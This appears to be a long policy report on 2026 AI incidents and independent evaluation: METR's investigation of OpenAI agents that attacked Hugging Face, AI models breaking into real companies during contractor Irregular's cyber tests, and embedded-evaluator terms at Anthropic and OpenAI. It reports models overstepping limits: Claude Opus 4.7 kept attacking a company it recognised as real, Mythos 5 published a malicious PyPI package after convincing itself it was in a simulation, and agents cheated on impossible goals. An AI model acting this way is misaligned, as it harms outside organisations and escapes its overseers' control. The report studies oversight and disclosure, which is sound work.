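METR had published its proposal for in-depth investigations on 28 July, the day before the agreement with OpenAI. Investigators would mainly try to find out what motives led to the misbehaviour and how training had produced them. METR also wanted them to ask whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, whether the behaviour had appeared suddenly, and whether the company's fixes would deal with the cause.

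The August investigation fell well short of this:

| What METR proposed | What the investigators had |
|---|---|
| Run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour | Access to Sol, but not to the internal model behind about 95% of the agents |
| Read complete transcripts | About 1,300 transcripts, covering a bit over 90% of activity on the main board from 7 to 13 July |
| Interview staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
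| Search the training data for similar behaviour | Outside the agreed scope |
| Retrain models without parts of the data, for an especially thorough investigation | Outside the agreed scope |
| Take weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days on site |

The biggest gap in the investigation is that METR and Redwood could not use the model. OpenAI calls it a "highly-persistent internal model" and describes it as a research model that it did not intend to release. After the incident, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted it, and said that its own researchers could not use it either. This was an understandable precaution with a model that had just led an attack on another company, but it prevented the most obvious experiments. Investigators could not give the model the same task without the impossible goal, or tell it that nobody would check its transcript, to see whether it still cheated.

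Without such experiments, the investigators could describe the reasons the agents gave but could establish little about what caused the behaviour. For example, agents on the message board often accepted assignments from agents they had never encountered. Some ruined their chances of completing their own tasks to gather information for the others. One researcher pointed out that OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate in certain situations, which could explain this. If so, changing that training might fix part of the problem. The investigators could not pursue the idea because the causes of the behaviour were out of scope.

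This investigation was a good example of the narrower, quicker kind that METR had also suggested. The report came out about six weeks after Hugging Face shut out the agents. A full root-cause study would probably still have been in progress when OpenAI began releasing its next major model in early September.

### What OpenAI could remove

OpenAI agreed at the start that the investigators could describe the broad scope and terms of their work. It had the right to remove any other non-public information from their report.

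OpenAI used this right mostly to protect intellectual property. The investigators' private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of raw chain of thought, but OpenAI allowed only thirty in the public version. The investigators paraphrased others, marking the paraphrases with curly brackets. This is a reasonable compromise, but readers cannot check the paraphrases against the originals, and the agents wrote in a dense shorthand that even the investigators sometimes struggled to understand. OpenAI also removed some figures, part of one agent's name, and some context about how it had trained and used the internal model. That context concerns the origins of the behaviour, which the investigation already could not examine.

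When OpenAI removed something from the report, it and the investigators tried to agree on a note telling readers about the cut. A "redaction summary statement" on the first page says that, apart from the cuts noted in the text, "OpenAI redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions."

If OpenAI had cut an important fact and rejected every note the investigators proposed, the investigators could not honestly have published that sentence. They would have had to say that something important was missing. Readers still wouldn't have known what it was, but they would have had reason to be suspicious. A company that wants to avoid such a warning therefore has a reason to allow an honest note.

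The statement applies only to information that OpenAI removed, not to records that the investigators never received. It also depends on what the investigators considered important to their conclusions, which concerned only the seven questions. The statement could therefore be true even if the report didn't mention an attack on an unrelated company.

It also does not cover changes that the investigators made themselves. OpenAI commented on several drafts, and the investigators adjusted the structure, emphasis and tone in response. In another footnote, they acknowledge that their worry about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents affected their judgment while drafting, editing and negotiating redactions, but they stand by their substantive claims.

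It is good that they disclosed this, because most readers could not have known otherwise. But readers still can't tell which passages would have been harsher. The facts in the report are unflattering to OpenAI, so the worry probably affected the tone more than the findings. Cotra was blunter when writing for herself. Mother Jones quotes her as saying that, compared with the incidents of six months earlier, this one felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". The terms evidently let her draw alarming conclusions from what OpenAI had allowed to be published.

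### Whether the investigation was independent

Critics have a strong case against the word "independent" in the report's title. OpenAI chose which dates the investigators could examine, supplied all their evidence, paid for the computing and could cut non-public facts from the report. It will also decide whether to invite METR to investigate future incidents. Plane crash investigators would not normally accept such terms from an airline. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI dictated the terms and limited the scope to a single week. The formal period was longer, but nearly all the transcripts came from one week.

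METR says OpenAI was very forthcoming. OpenAI shared more than a thousand transcripts that it attested were unredacted, answered questions during an unusually busy period, and twice brought the investigators back to deal with gaps in the evidence. METR thinks this sets "an excellent precedent" for outside investigations.

The negotiations over the transcripts give some support to both sides. On 3 August, the investigators asked OpenAI for broader data. They offered to continue without it if they could explain in the report what was missing, and OpenAI accepted, saying the full request would take too long. Four days later, the investigators submitted a draft in which they warned that they might have missed important events because their transcripts covered only a minority of the attack. OpenAI confirmed the gap and assembled a much larger set of transcripts within days.

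OpenAI deserves credit for sharing more of the activity when it could have published a report based on 30% of it. Its own check supported sharing more, but the draft also gave it a reason to do so, because otherwise the public report would have carried a prominent warning about incomplete evidence. The investigators had no formal right of access, so their right to describe the limits of their work may have helped them get more evidence.

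The investigation was independent in that the investigators reached their own conclusions and OpenAI did not stop them from publishing embarrassing ones. But they did not have independent control over its scope or their access, which limited the conclusions they could reach. METR is right that the investigation sets a good precedent compared with a company investigating itself, though it would set a bad one if other developers concluded that they should choose an investigation's dates.

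The precedent also doesn't bind OpenAI or anyone else. Cooperation of this kind depends partly on employees who want outsiders to see what happened. OpenAI later dismissed three safety researchers, and a commenter quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* described them as central to the investigation.

The investigation began only after the attack was public. Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic congressman from Virginia, told The Indian Express that he believed the incident was unprecedented but couldn't be sure, because companies still report such incidents voluntarily.

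## Break-outs during tests run by the contractor Irregular

Models under test had broken into real companies before the attack on Hugging Face. One of Anthropic's models did so in April 2026 and one of Google's in May, and neither lab knew until late July. Both break-ins happened during tests built by the contractor Irregular. Models from OpenAI and Meta also broke into outside systems during Irregular's tests.

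Irregular builds simulated computer networks and measures how well AI models can attack them. Dan Lahav and Omer Nevo founded it in 2023 as Pattern Labs, and it tested OpenAI's o3 under that name. It has about 35 employees, and investors valued it at $450 million in 2025, according to Globes' *Israeli AI testing startup makes CNBC headlines*. Each lab normally sees only its own tests, but Irregular works for several rival labs and can find out that one fault has affected all of them.

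### How the tests went wrong

Irregular typically runs thousands of simulations before a lab releases a model, and usually has 48 to 72 hours to run them, according to its *Addressing Recent Incidents*. One scenario tested whether a model could help a malicious employee get into a company's production database. Irregular invented the company and gave the model the company's name and the target's addresses in the simulated network.

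The invented name matched the domain of a real website. The test machines could also reach the internet, although Anthropic and OpenAI had told their models otherwise. In a small fraction of runs, models attacked the real company.

Irregular attributes the name to a human oversight. Anthropic says the internet access resulted from a misunderstanding with Irregular, and that either company could have caught the problem by checking the connections beforehand or monitoring the tests as they ran.

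Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, a Claude model broke into the systems of a real organisation. All six involved Irregular's test environment, but they form three quite different incidents:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the company with the matching name in four runs. It took credentials and reached a database containing several hundred rows of real data. In every run it recognised that the company was real, and it carried on anyway.
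- Mythos 5 published a booby-trapped software package on PyPI, a public registry of Python code. Fifteen real systems ran the package in the hour or so before PyPI removed it. One belonged to a security company, and Mythos 5 used credentials from it to get further into that company's systems. Early on, the model had reasoned that this would be wrong on the real internet. It then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026.
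- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it worked out that the company was real.

Anthropic considers these incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because it had told the models that they were in a simulation. This explanation is reasonable for the third incident but fits Opus 4.7 less well, since that model kept attacking after recognising that a target was real. In two of its four runs, however, it concluded that the real company must be part of the exercise.

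### When each lab knew

Anthropic began its review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had attacked Hugging Face. Anthropic identified all three incidents the next day and told Irregular on 27 July. OpenAI (2026) says Irregular notified it on 29 July. Irregular said in a statement, reported in Business Today's *Now, Google Gemini becomes latest AI model to break out*, that it had notified all the relevant labs in late July.

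| Lab | Break-ins | Lab learned | Public learned | Time from break-in to publication | Time from lab's knowledge to publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Earliest in April | 24 July, from its own review | 30 July | 13 to 17 weeks for the earliest | 6 days |
| OpenAI | Date not published | 29 July, from Irregular | 4 August | Unknown | 6 days |
| Meta | Date not published | Late July, from Irregular | 5 August | Unknown | 5 to 9 days |
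| Google | May | Late July, from Irregular | 18 September | 16 to 20 weeks | About 7 weeks |

The last column assumes that Irregular contacted Meta and Google between 27 July, when it heard from Anthropic, and the end of the month.

OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face therefore led, within about ten days, to the discovery of other break-ins involving models from four labs. This is a strong practical argument for publishing incidents. If OpenAI had kept quiet, Anthropic might not have searched its old transcripts, and Irregular might have gone on using the faulty test.

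Anthropic and OpenAI published their own accounts. Meta confirmed its case on the day The Information, a technology news site, reported it, according to The Straits Times' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*. The Information said that Meta's model, Muse Spark 1.1, had altered the internal systems of the company it broke into. Meta told CNN it would publish a full retrospective once it had all the facts (Gold (2026), *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*).

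Google waited much longer. It confirmed the break-ins only after The Wall Street Journal asked about them, according to Gulf News' *Google Gemini breached three companies during cybersecurity test*. Its Gemini model had guessed a password to get into the company with the matching name. In two other tests, it found publicly exposed login details and used them to get into two more companies.

The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) reports that Google had decided the incidents did not require public disclosure. Google said that Gemini had caused no damage and had stopped once it identified the targets as real. It also compared the episode to a bug bounty, in which a company invites outside researchers to look for security flaws and report them, but the three companies had not invited Gemini. Google has not said which version of Gemini was involved,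 so customers cannot tell whether they were using it.

The labs have said less about when the affected organisations found out. Anthropic tried to contact all three organisations affected in its case on 27 July, at least 12 weeks after the earliest break-in. Neither of the two it reached had noticed anything, and three days later it was still trying to reach the third. OpenAI says "affected third parties were notified", but not by whom or when. Google says it informed the three companies and federal authorities, but coverage of its statement gives no dates. Coverage of Meta's statement does not identify who notified the company its model attacked.

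### What Irregular told the public

On 7 August, a reporter asked Irregular whether any clients besides Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had been affected. A spokesperson replied that the investigation was continuing and that the company could not "go into further details" (Martin (2026), in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*). Irregular later said that it had already told Google by then.

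A week later, Irregular published its findings. It said it had waited for "all relevant customers" to comment publicly, out of respect for their own processes, though elsewhere in the same post it said it had waited for "some of the relevant parties". Google did not comment for another five weeks, so anyone who read the first statement would reasonably have concluded that only the three labs already named were affected. In September, Constantin (2026) reported in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* that Irregular considered all four labs' cases to be one issue.

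Irregular also says in its post that the issue came from a single test scenario and that the labs' disclosures were "not materially separate incidents". The matching name probably explains the OpenAI and Meta cases and one of Google's. But it can't explain the software package on PyPI, and Anthropic says each of its three incidents involved a different scenario. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, similarly objected in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* that several incidents can share a cause without being one incident.

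The post does not give the number of incidents. The labs' figures add up to eight victims, three each for Anthropic and Google and one each for OpenAI and Meta. Irregular says that models from a few of its clients were involved in the incident with the matching name, so several labs may have counted the same company. If all four did, there could be as few as five victims. Each lab would know only about its own model's attacks, but Irregular should be able to work out the real number of victims.

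Woodward thought an outside reader could not check anything in the post. The Record contrasted the post with AISI's report on its own test incident earlier that month, which gave the number of incidents, the models and the times of detection. The Record also criticised Irregular for not saying whether the victims had been told. That criticism seems unfair, because the post says that Irregular "ensured that the affected parties were notified".

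### Why a contractor might stay quiet

Irregular's mistakes had helped cause the incidents, so a full account would have embarrassed both Irregular and the labs that pay it. Google evidently preferred not to publish, and if Irregular had named Google in August, its other clients would have learned that it might name them too. Irregular has only a handful of very large customers, which gave it a powerful reason to say nothing.

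In Irregular's defence, it acted quickly. It disabled the faulty test, and it warned OpenAI within two days of hearing from Anthropic. It also warned Meta and Google, which compete with OpenAI and Anthropic. These steps probably did more to prevent further harm than a public statement would have. Most contractors would also let a client decide whether to announce its own incident.

Irregular's contracts may have prevented it from publishing what it learned on its own. Neither Irregular nor the labs have published the confidentiality terms. If its contract with OpenAI resembles the excerpts OpenAI has made public, Irregular would have needed OpenAI's written approval to publish. Irregular says companies should agree in advance on how to share evidence such as transcripts, which suggests that its existing arrangements did not cover this well.

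No published account shows Irregular reporting the incidents to an authority. In August, The Record found that neither Irregular nor its clients had said publicly whether they had told regulators. Google's September statement is the only one from the four labs that mentions federal authorities, and it does not name them.

The labs had reason to favour blaming the contractor, because a contractor's mistake is much less worrying for them than a model that attacks real companies by choice. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Meta blamed Irregular for incorrectly giving its model internet access. Irregular wrote that the incident revealed nothing particularly notable about any model, because the real website was poorly protected and most frontier models could have broken into it. This may be true of the models' hacking abilities, but it leaves out how differently the models behaved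 once they recognised that the target was real.

Outsiders could test these explanations by reading the transcripts. Anthropic promised to release a lightly redacted transcript of the PyPI attack and was discussing a review in which METR would see all the transcripts and have some access to the models. The public has to rely on Google's statement that Gemini stopped.

### Whether Irregular should have noticed

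Irregular missed the break-ins for about three months, and Anthropic found them first. Irregular argues they were very hard to spot. It asks models to carry out attacks, so its logs are full of them and ordinary security software raises alarms constantly. It says the incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps.

This is a good explanation of why a person skimming the logs would miss an attack on a real company, but a less convincing one of why nobody noticed the internet connection. If a test machine is supposed to be sealed off, any traffic leaving the network is a warning sign, whether or not it looks like an attack. According to Globes, experts quoted by CNBC also thought that monitoring could have revealed the connection in time to stop the tests.

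The check would be harder to apply if some of Irregular's other tests deliberately allowed internet access. Irregular says controlled access is sometimes essential because real attackers use the internet, but it does not say how many of its tests allowed it.

### What changed afterwards

Irregular has cut off internet access for all the models it tests until it has a new way to contain them, a person familiar with the matter told Semafor. By Irregular's own reasoning, this makes some tests less realistic. The company also plans to check its invented names before each run, review more of the models' actions by hand, and publish a white paper on running cyber tests safely. Justin Elze of the security consultancy TrustedSec told The Record he would have expected Irregular to solve its monitoring problems before selling the service.

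Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on the first day of its review. It said it would monitor test transcripts continuously and check its contractors more rigorously. It described Irregular's part in the failure but said it would approach the fixes as if the responsibility were its own. OpenAI announced a review of its rules for outside testing, covering when to allow internet access or weaker safeguards, when to stop a test, and how evaluators should notify it of incidents. Google said it had worked with its testing partner on changes to the process but did not describe them. OpenAI and Anthropic have continued to work with Irregular.

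These changes mostly aim to prevent another break-in or alert the lab sooner. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* says that testing contracts usually cover one engagement and not the evaluator's underlying systems. If an evaluator finds a fault three months later, it may be unable to tell a client whether that client's tests were affected. Better records would let the client find out, but the client could still keep the answer to itself.

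The American government's October guidance, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026), also asks organisations to report incidents to officials. It covers those that evaluate AI agents as well as those that train them, so it applies to Irregular. The break-ins would probably count as control incidents, because the models attacked real companies without being told to. If the guidance had existed in July, Irregular could have followed it by telling the government about Gemini without waiting for Google. But the guidance is voluntary, so it would not have released Irregular from a contract that required silence.

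## METR's team inside Anthropic

In October 2026, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and access close to that of its own risk assessment teams. It said it could not veto what they published about incidents. These terms are stronger than those of the Hugging Face investigation, in which OpenAI could remove any non-public information. But three weeks later, METR published a study of AI research at Anthropic without most of its best evidence, which Anthropic had cut under separate terms that gave it a much broader right to redact.

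### From Amodei's pledge to the October terms

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. As part of this, he committed Anthropic to hosting embedded evaluators, whose staff work inside a developer for weeks or months with access to its internal systems. He said outside evaluators should have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI said outside evaluators should have editorial independence.

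In private, both companies were asking for much more control. On 5 October they were still seeking strict editorial control, two people familiar with the talks told Reuters (*Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, The Indian Express). The companies worried that evaluators would take secrets to rivals. One idea was to have lab employees watch the embedded teams as they worked. Another was to bar evaluators embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time.

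Both ideas would make it harder to find incidents. Employees may say less to an evaluator when a colleague is watching. Irregular could warn several labs about one faulty test only because the firm worked for all of them.

One person said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed by 8 October. Anthropic told Reuters that the report did not accurately describe "all of" its discussions, which is not a full denial. It said that evaluators it had worked with before control their methods, conclusions and what they publish. With new evaluators, it reserves the right to comment on reports and approve them.

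METR published its conditions in *Our approach to working with AI companies* on 14 October, the day before Anthropic's announcement. It wants developers to allow private staff interviews and timely publication, and to disclose redactions and limits on access, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Interviews had already proved useful in the Hugging Face investigation, and the Frontier Risk Report would have benefited from faster publication.

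### What METR can see and publish

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Anthropic wants evaluators to see this information and then share evidence and conclusions with the public, so it gives METR what it calls employee-like access. It also encourages its staff to talk to the METR team as they would to colleagues who work on alignment, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. These conversations should help METR make sense of the records.

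METR can publish assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and safety practices without prior approval. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, Anthropic can require only limited redactions, for example of customer data, legally privileged information and certain details of model architecture. METR can publicly dispute a redaction as long as it does not reveal what Anthropic removed.

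It is not entirely clear how these categories work. A later report by CNA describes the same three kinds of information as off limits to METR, which would mean METR cannot see them at all. Both descriptions could be true. The difference matters because METR can protest when Anthropic cuts a passage from its draft, but may not know about a document it never saw. The words "such as" also leave open whether Anthropic could redact anything else.

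These limits should not hinder the reporting of most incidents. In the invented case, METR's team could find the ticket about the disabled monitor, ask the engineer what happened and publish an account without customer data or anything about the model's architecture.

Legal privilege could cause more trouble. Companies often have lawyers direct investigations of serious security breaches, which can make the resulting documents privileged. Privilege generally protects communications with lawyers, not the underlying facts, so METR could still report what the logs showed. But it might have to do without the company's own analysis of what went wrong.

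METR is the only evaluator with this much access. Anthropic is developing three tiers:

| Tier | Access | Right to publish | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Enough for a narrow investigation | Only with Anthropic's approval | SecureBio |
| Second | More information | No approval needed; evaluator can publicly dispute redactions | None named |
| Third | Employee-like | Similar to the second tier | METR |

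SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, one of a series in which the company assesses the dangers of its own models. SecureBio published a pilot review of the previous report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and stronger publication rights after the current review.

Anthropic might reasonably want to get to know an evaluator before giving up the right to approve its reports. But this arrangement gives SecureBio a reason to be gentle in the review that will decide whether it gets better terms. The arrangement also falls short of the freedom from editorial control that Amodei described, although Anthropic could answer that a narrow review is not an embedded evaluation.

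Faculty, the Accenture business, was supposed to be Anthropic's first embedded evaluator. Its planned work includes evaluating models, attacking them to find weaknesses, and checking whether they behave as intended. When Anthropic announced the partnership in September, the two companies were still working out what Faculty could see and how it would report its findings. In October, Anthropic said all its partnerships except METR's were at an early stage, with more limited access and publication rights.

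### How much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research

METR's November report was the first major result of its deeper access to Anthropic, but it did not come from the October agreement. Anthropic and METR began planning the work earlier in the year, and METR carried it out between 12 August and 29 October. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the work was separate from the embedded evaluations (statement reproduced in ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

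METR wanted to know whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, how much of any speedup was due to AI, and whether anything was likely to slow it down. If AI greatly speeds up the development of more capable AI, dangerous abilities could appear before anyone has prepared for them.

thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's summary of what Anthropic shared. It included benchmark scores for internal models, figures on training compute (the computing power used to train models), and historical data on how efficiently Anthropic's methods used it. METR also saw how much staff were spending on AI agents, how much code they were producing, and which employees the company credited with particular advances. It interviewed about 15 key staff on a wide range of topics set in advance, leaving out particularly sensitive ones. Two researchers whom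 METR considered the company's best informed on the subject met with it often. In a few cases Anthropic withheld relevant information that it considered too sensitive.

The main measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. METR compared how fast this number grew before and after October 2025.

| Measure | Estimate | Uncertainty |
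|---|---|---|
| Growth in benchmark scores since October 2025, compared with before | 1.9 times as fast | 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 |
| METR's overall judgment of progress on well-specified tasks, compared with March 2024 to October 2025 | About twice as fast | METR would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3 |
| Share of the current acceleration that comes from using AI | About 80% | Very uncertain |
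| Staff's own estimate of their productivity with the best internal model | About 12 times as productive | METR considers this very weak evidence |

Anthropic had published a lower estimate of 1.7 in the system card for its Haiku 5.5 model. METR's benchmark figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic had not released, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three of these between July and October. Internal access clearly changed the answer here, because an outsider who tested only public models would have missed part of the acceleration.

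METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It thought causes other than AI had probably played a large role in late 2025, and that AI accounted for more of the acceleration later. If the company is now moving at twice its old speed and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, without AI it would move at roughly 1.2 times its old speed.

The staff estimate, which sounds far more dramatic, came from informal Slack polls that employees answered without much thought. Individual productivity also differs from the whole company's progress, because a researcher who writes code 12 times as fast may still have to wait for an experiment to run.

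METR had criticised this kind of evidence before. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the automated research section of Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR thought a staff survey the report relied on provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because of its sample size and Anthropic's framing. It also said that Anthropic's argument left out the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it fully. Six months later, METR found that this had probably happened. The May review shows that METR could publish unfavourable conclusions about Anthropic before the October terms existed.

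The estimate of a doubling could still be too high or too low. The index concentrates on tasks with easily checked results, so it may overstate how much the models have improved at other work. Growth between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent rate look more impressive. But some growth rates may have risen further in recent months, and the index has sometimes understated growth in the models' real-world effects.

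METR found no significant bottleneck that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. It was not confident in this finding, because its view of several possible bottlenecks had changed as it received more detailed information. Readers of the public version have much less information, because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

### Publishing a conclusion without the evidence

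METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. In the public version, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The terms allowed Anthropic to redact any non-public information, according to a German translation of METR's report that uncutnews.ch published as *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*. METR could freely publish its overall conclusions about risk. It could also disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the missing material.

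As with the Frontier Risk Report, METR controlled its conclusions but not how much of the supporting evidence it could show. In the November report, METR says it thinks progress has roughly doubled. Readers can check the benchmark figures, but little of the evidence that persuaded METR.

METR tried to make up for this by including a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss, though some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the redacted information. It acknowledged that the public would have to rely on its judgment much more than was ideal.

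METR said that much of the missing evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR's own team disagreed about some of it, and Anthropic's researchers were unsure too. Other experts might have come to different conclusions, so letting them see the evidence would have helped most where it was ambiguous. The missing evidence would matter less if it all supported the same conclusion, because a trustworthy summary could then replace it.

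McCandlish acknowledged, "We redacted a lot," and accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He argued that publishing exactly what drove the acceleration would have exposed commercial secrets and shown other developers how to go faster, making the risks worse. This is a serious argument for keeping the evidence from competitors, since a report warning about dangerously fast progress should not help them speed up, but it doesn't justify withholding the evidence from a government body that could read the full report in confidence. thezvi relays the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and thinks Congress should ask for the full report.

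It is unclear whether the October terms would have prevented these cuts. If those terms allow Anthropic to redact only customer data, privileged information and details of model architecture, Anthropic could not have removed much of what it did, such as general data on research efficiency. But the list may not be complete. In its October announcement, Anthropic gave "compute or training information" as an example of information too commercially sensitive to publish. If METR's new agreement allows redactions on that ground, Anthropic could cut much of the same evidence again. METR could then dispute the redactions publicly, but readers would still not see the evidence.

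The November report is also a weak test of whether METR can publish something that would hurt Anthropic. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, the company was planning to sell shares to the public later that month, in what could be the largest offering ever. A finding that its models are improving twice as fast as before is alarming for safety but may appeal to investors. McCandlish said many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

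METR's Ajeya Cotra said Anthropic seemed to have already crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own safety commitments. She based this on her reading of the report and the policy. McCandlish said Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where it stood against the policy. METR's freedom to publish its conclusion was therefore of some use even without the evidence, because it gave outsiders grounds to ask whether Anthropic was following its own rules.

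### Objections to the arrangement

Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says that six people cannot audit a frontier lab. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he argues that a team with this access also receives as many documents as an employee does, so it will spend most of its time keeping up with them and leave some things unreviewed. Anthropic had compared the arrangement to the examiners regulators station in large banks, and Krell replied that those banks get whole teams of examiners. He wants the number of evaluators to grow as models become more capable.

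Krell is right about incidents. The three people who investigated the Hugging Face attack could not read all the records of that one event themselves, so six people looking for unknown incidents across a whole company will probably miss some. A small team is better suited to a defined question, such as whether research has sped up, because it can ask for the data it needs.

Anthropic can answer that SecureBio and Faculty cover other risks, and that it is in early discussions with several more organisations, including Hugging Face. METR would find it difficult to provide more people because it has trouble hiring. METR is also taking part in the more limited pilot that OpenAI began in November, which thezvi describes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

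Faculty's financial independence is a separate concern. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally, yet it is paying directly for Accenture's part in their partnership. Accenture has many other clients, so it may not depend on Anthropic as a small evaluator would, but Faculty's managers would still have a reason to avoid upsetting such a large customer.

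Anthropic replies that there is no settled alternative yet. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, says evaluators are useful only if people can trust their reports. This would be easier to judge if Anthropic and Faculty published their terms.

METR refuses payment from the labs and cannot accept donations from their employees, but it still depends on Anthropic for access. Rumman Chowdhury, a US science envoy for AI under President Biden, told Reuters that control over access gives labs leverage over what evaluators report. She said evaluators know that their privileged access "comes at a cost".

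The published descriptions of METR's terms mention neither a minimum period nor any limit on Anthropic's ability to end the arrangement. No outside rule sets these terms. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page agreement that leading AI executives signed in late September, includes independent evaluation but does not specify how companies should arrange it. In a public letter signed by more than 200 researchers, evaluators ask for protection from retaliation and control over findings.

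Anthropic told Reuters that established evaluators control what they publish, but this does not address the problem. A right to publish without approval protects an evaluator less if it expects to lose its access after using it. Throwing METR out would do Anthropic some harm, because the company has made the arrangement public and METR has promised to describe the limits of its access in its report. That might deter Anthropic from ending the arrangement over an embarrassing finding, but it would do less to stop the company from quietly declining to renew it a year later.

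### Whether METR could tell a regulator

The announced terms cover publication, and nothing made public establishes that METR may report an incident at Anthropic directly to a regulator. If METR finds a serious incident, it can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval, and officials can read the published report. This gives METR a way to report an incident even if Anthropic chooses not to disclose it. The Frontier Risk Report did not provide one, because a company could have withdrawn without readers knowing.

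Publication is a poor way to handle an emergency, though. Suppose METR's team found that one of Anthropic's agents had stolen passwords from a hospital and could still use them. Publishing immediately might help other attackers, while waiting for a redaction review would leave the hospital exposed. METR would need to warn the hospital or a government agency privately, with enough detail for them to act. Whether it could do so without Anthropic's permission depends on confidentiality terms that the public descriptions do not cover. The conditions that Reuters reported from METR's October post do not include a right to warn authorities.

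METR already works with two public bodies that it could contact about an incident. Britain's AISI is a partner and donor, and the European AI Office pays METR for technical advice on assessing the risk that humans lose control of AI. But these relationships do not entitle METR to share Anthropic's confidential information.

If Anthropic insisted on redacting an important part of an incident report, METR could say publicly that it disagreed. Officials would then know that Anthropic was withholding something they might need, but they could get it only by persuading Anthropic or using a legal power to demand it.

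## OpenAI's embedded assessors and its dismissal of three employees

OpenAI announced its own embedded evaluations on 16 November 2026, with four organisations that it calls assessors. About six weeks earlier, it had dismissed three safety researchers, two of whom said OpenAI had given their contact with outside evaluators as the reason. OpenAI was therefore bringing in more evaluators at a time when its staff had cause to be nervous about talking to them.

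### The dismissals

Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni worked on safety and on getting models to follow human intentions. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for the outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face attack, and Balesni had also worked on the incident. All three had been open about their worries. According to thezvi, Balesni had publicly put the chance that AI kills everyone above 10%. Korbak had posted that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did but very happy that he was allowed to say so.

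OpenAI says the three broke its rules on accessing and handling sensitive information. It first told The Wall Street Journal that they had mishandled information "outside established company procedures". On 9 October it published a longer note, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. In it, the company's research leaders say that an internal investigation found a serious breach of trust beyond what the three had described in public, and that OpenAI does not dismiss people for raising concerns.

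Korbak gives a different account in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He says OpenAI told him it fired him for how he had communicated with METR, but that no one told him what he had said wrong or when, or put anything in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote. He believes OpenAI really fired him because he had spent months warning that it was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

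According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Balesni says OpenAI accused him in his exit call of "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". He took this as an accusation that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies, and he calls the stated reason a pretext.

OpenAI and the Journal's sources both say the case involved confidential information and an outside safety organisation. They disagree about whether the researchers shared anything they shouldn't have, and whether that was why OpenAI dismissed them. Someone whose job is to brief METR handles borderline information every day, so he could break a rule in good faith, and a company that wanted to dismiss him could find a breach if it looked for one. OpenAI says there was more to it than that, but its note does not identify the information or who received it. OpenAI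 says it prefers to keep employment matters private, which is a normal reason for saying little, but without those details outsiders can't check the accusation.

thezvi reports that most people outside OpenAI who discussed the case believed the researchers. Part of the reason is that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former employee, says the company fired him on a pretext after he took security concerns to its board. This history makes suspicion reasonable, though it is no evidence of what Korbak and Balesni did or didn't share.

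Korbak had worried that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR. In a letter to OpenAI's board members and safety committees, the three researchers urged the company to keep its promise to embed outside auditors. OpenAI said it agreed with their recommendations, and METR was one of the four assessors it announced in November. That is evidence against Korbak's fear, but it doesn't settle why the three lost their jobs.

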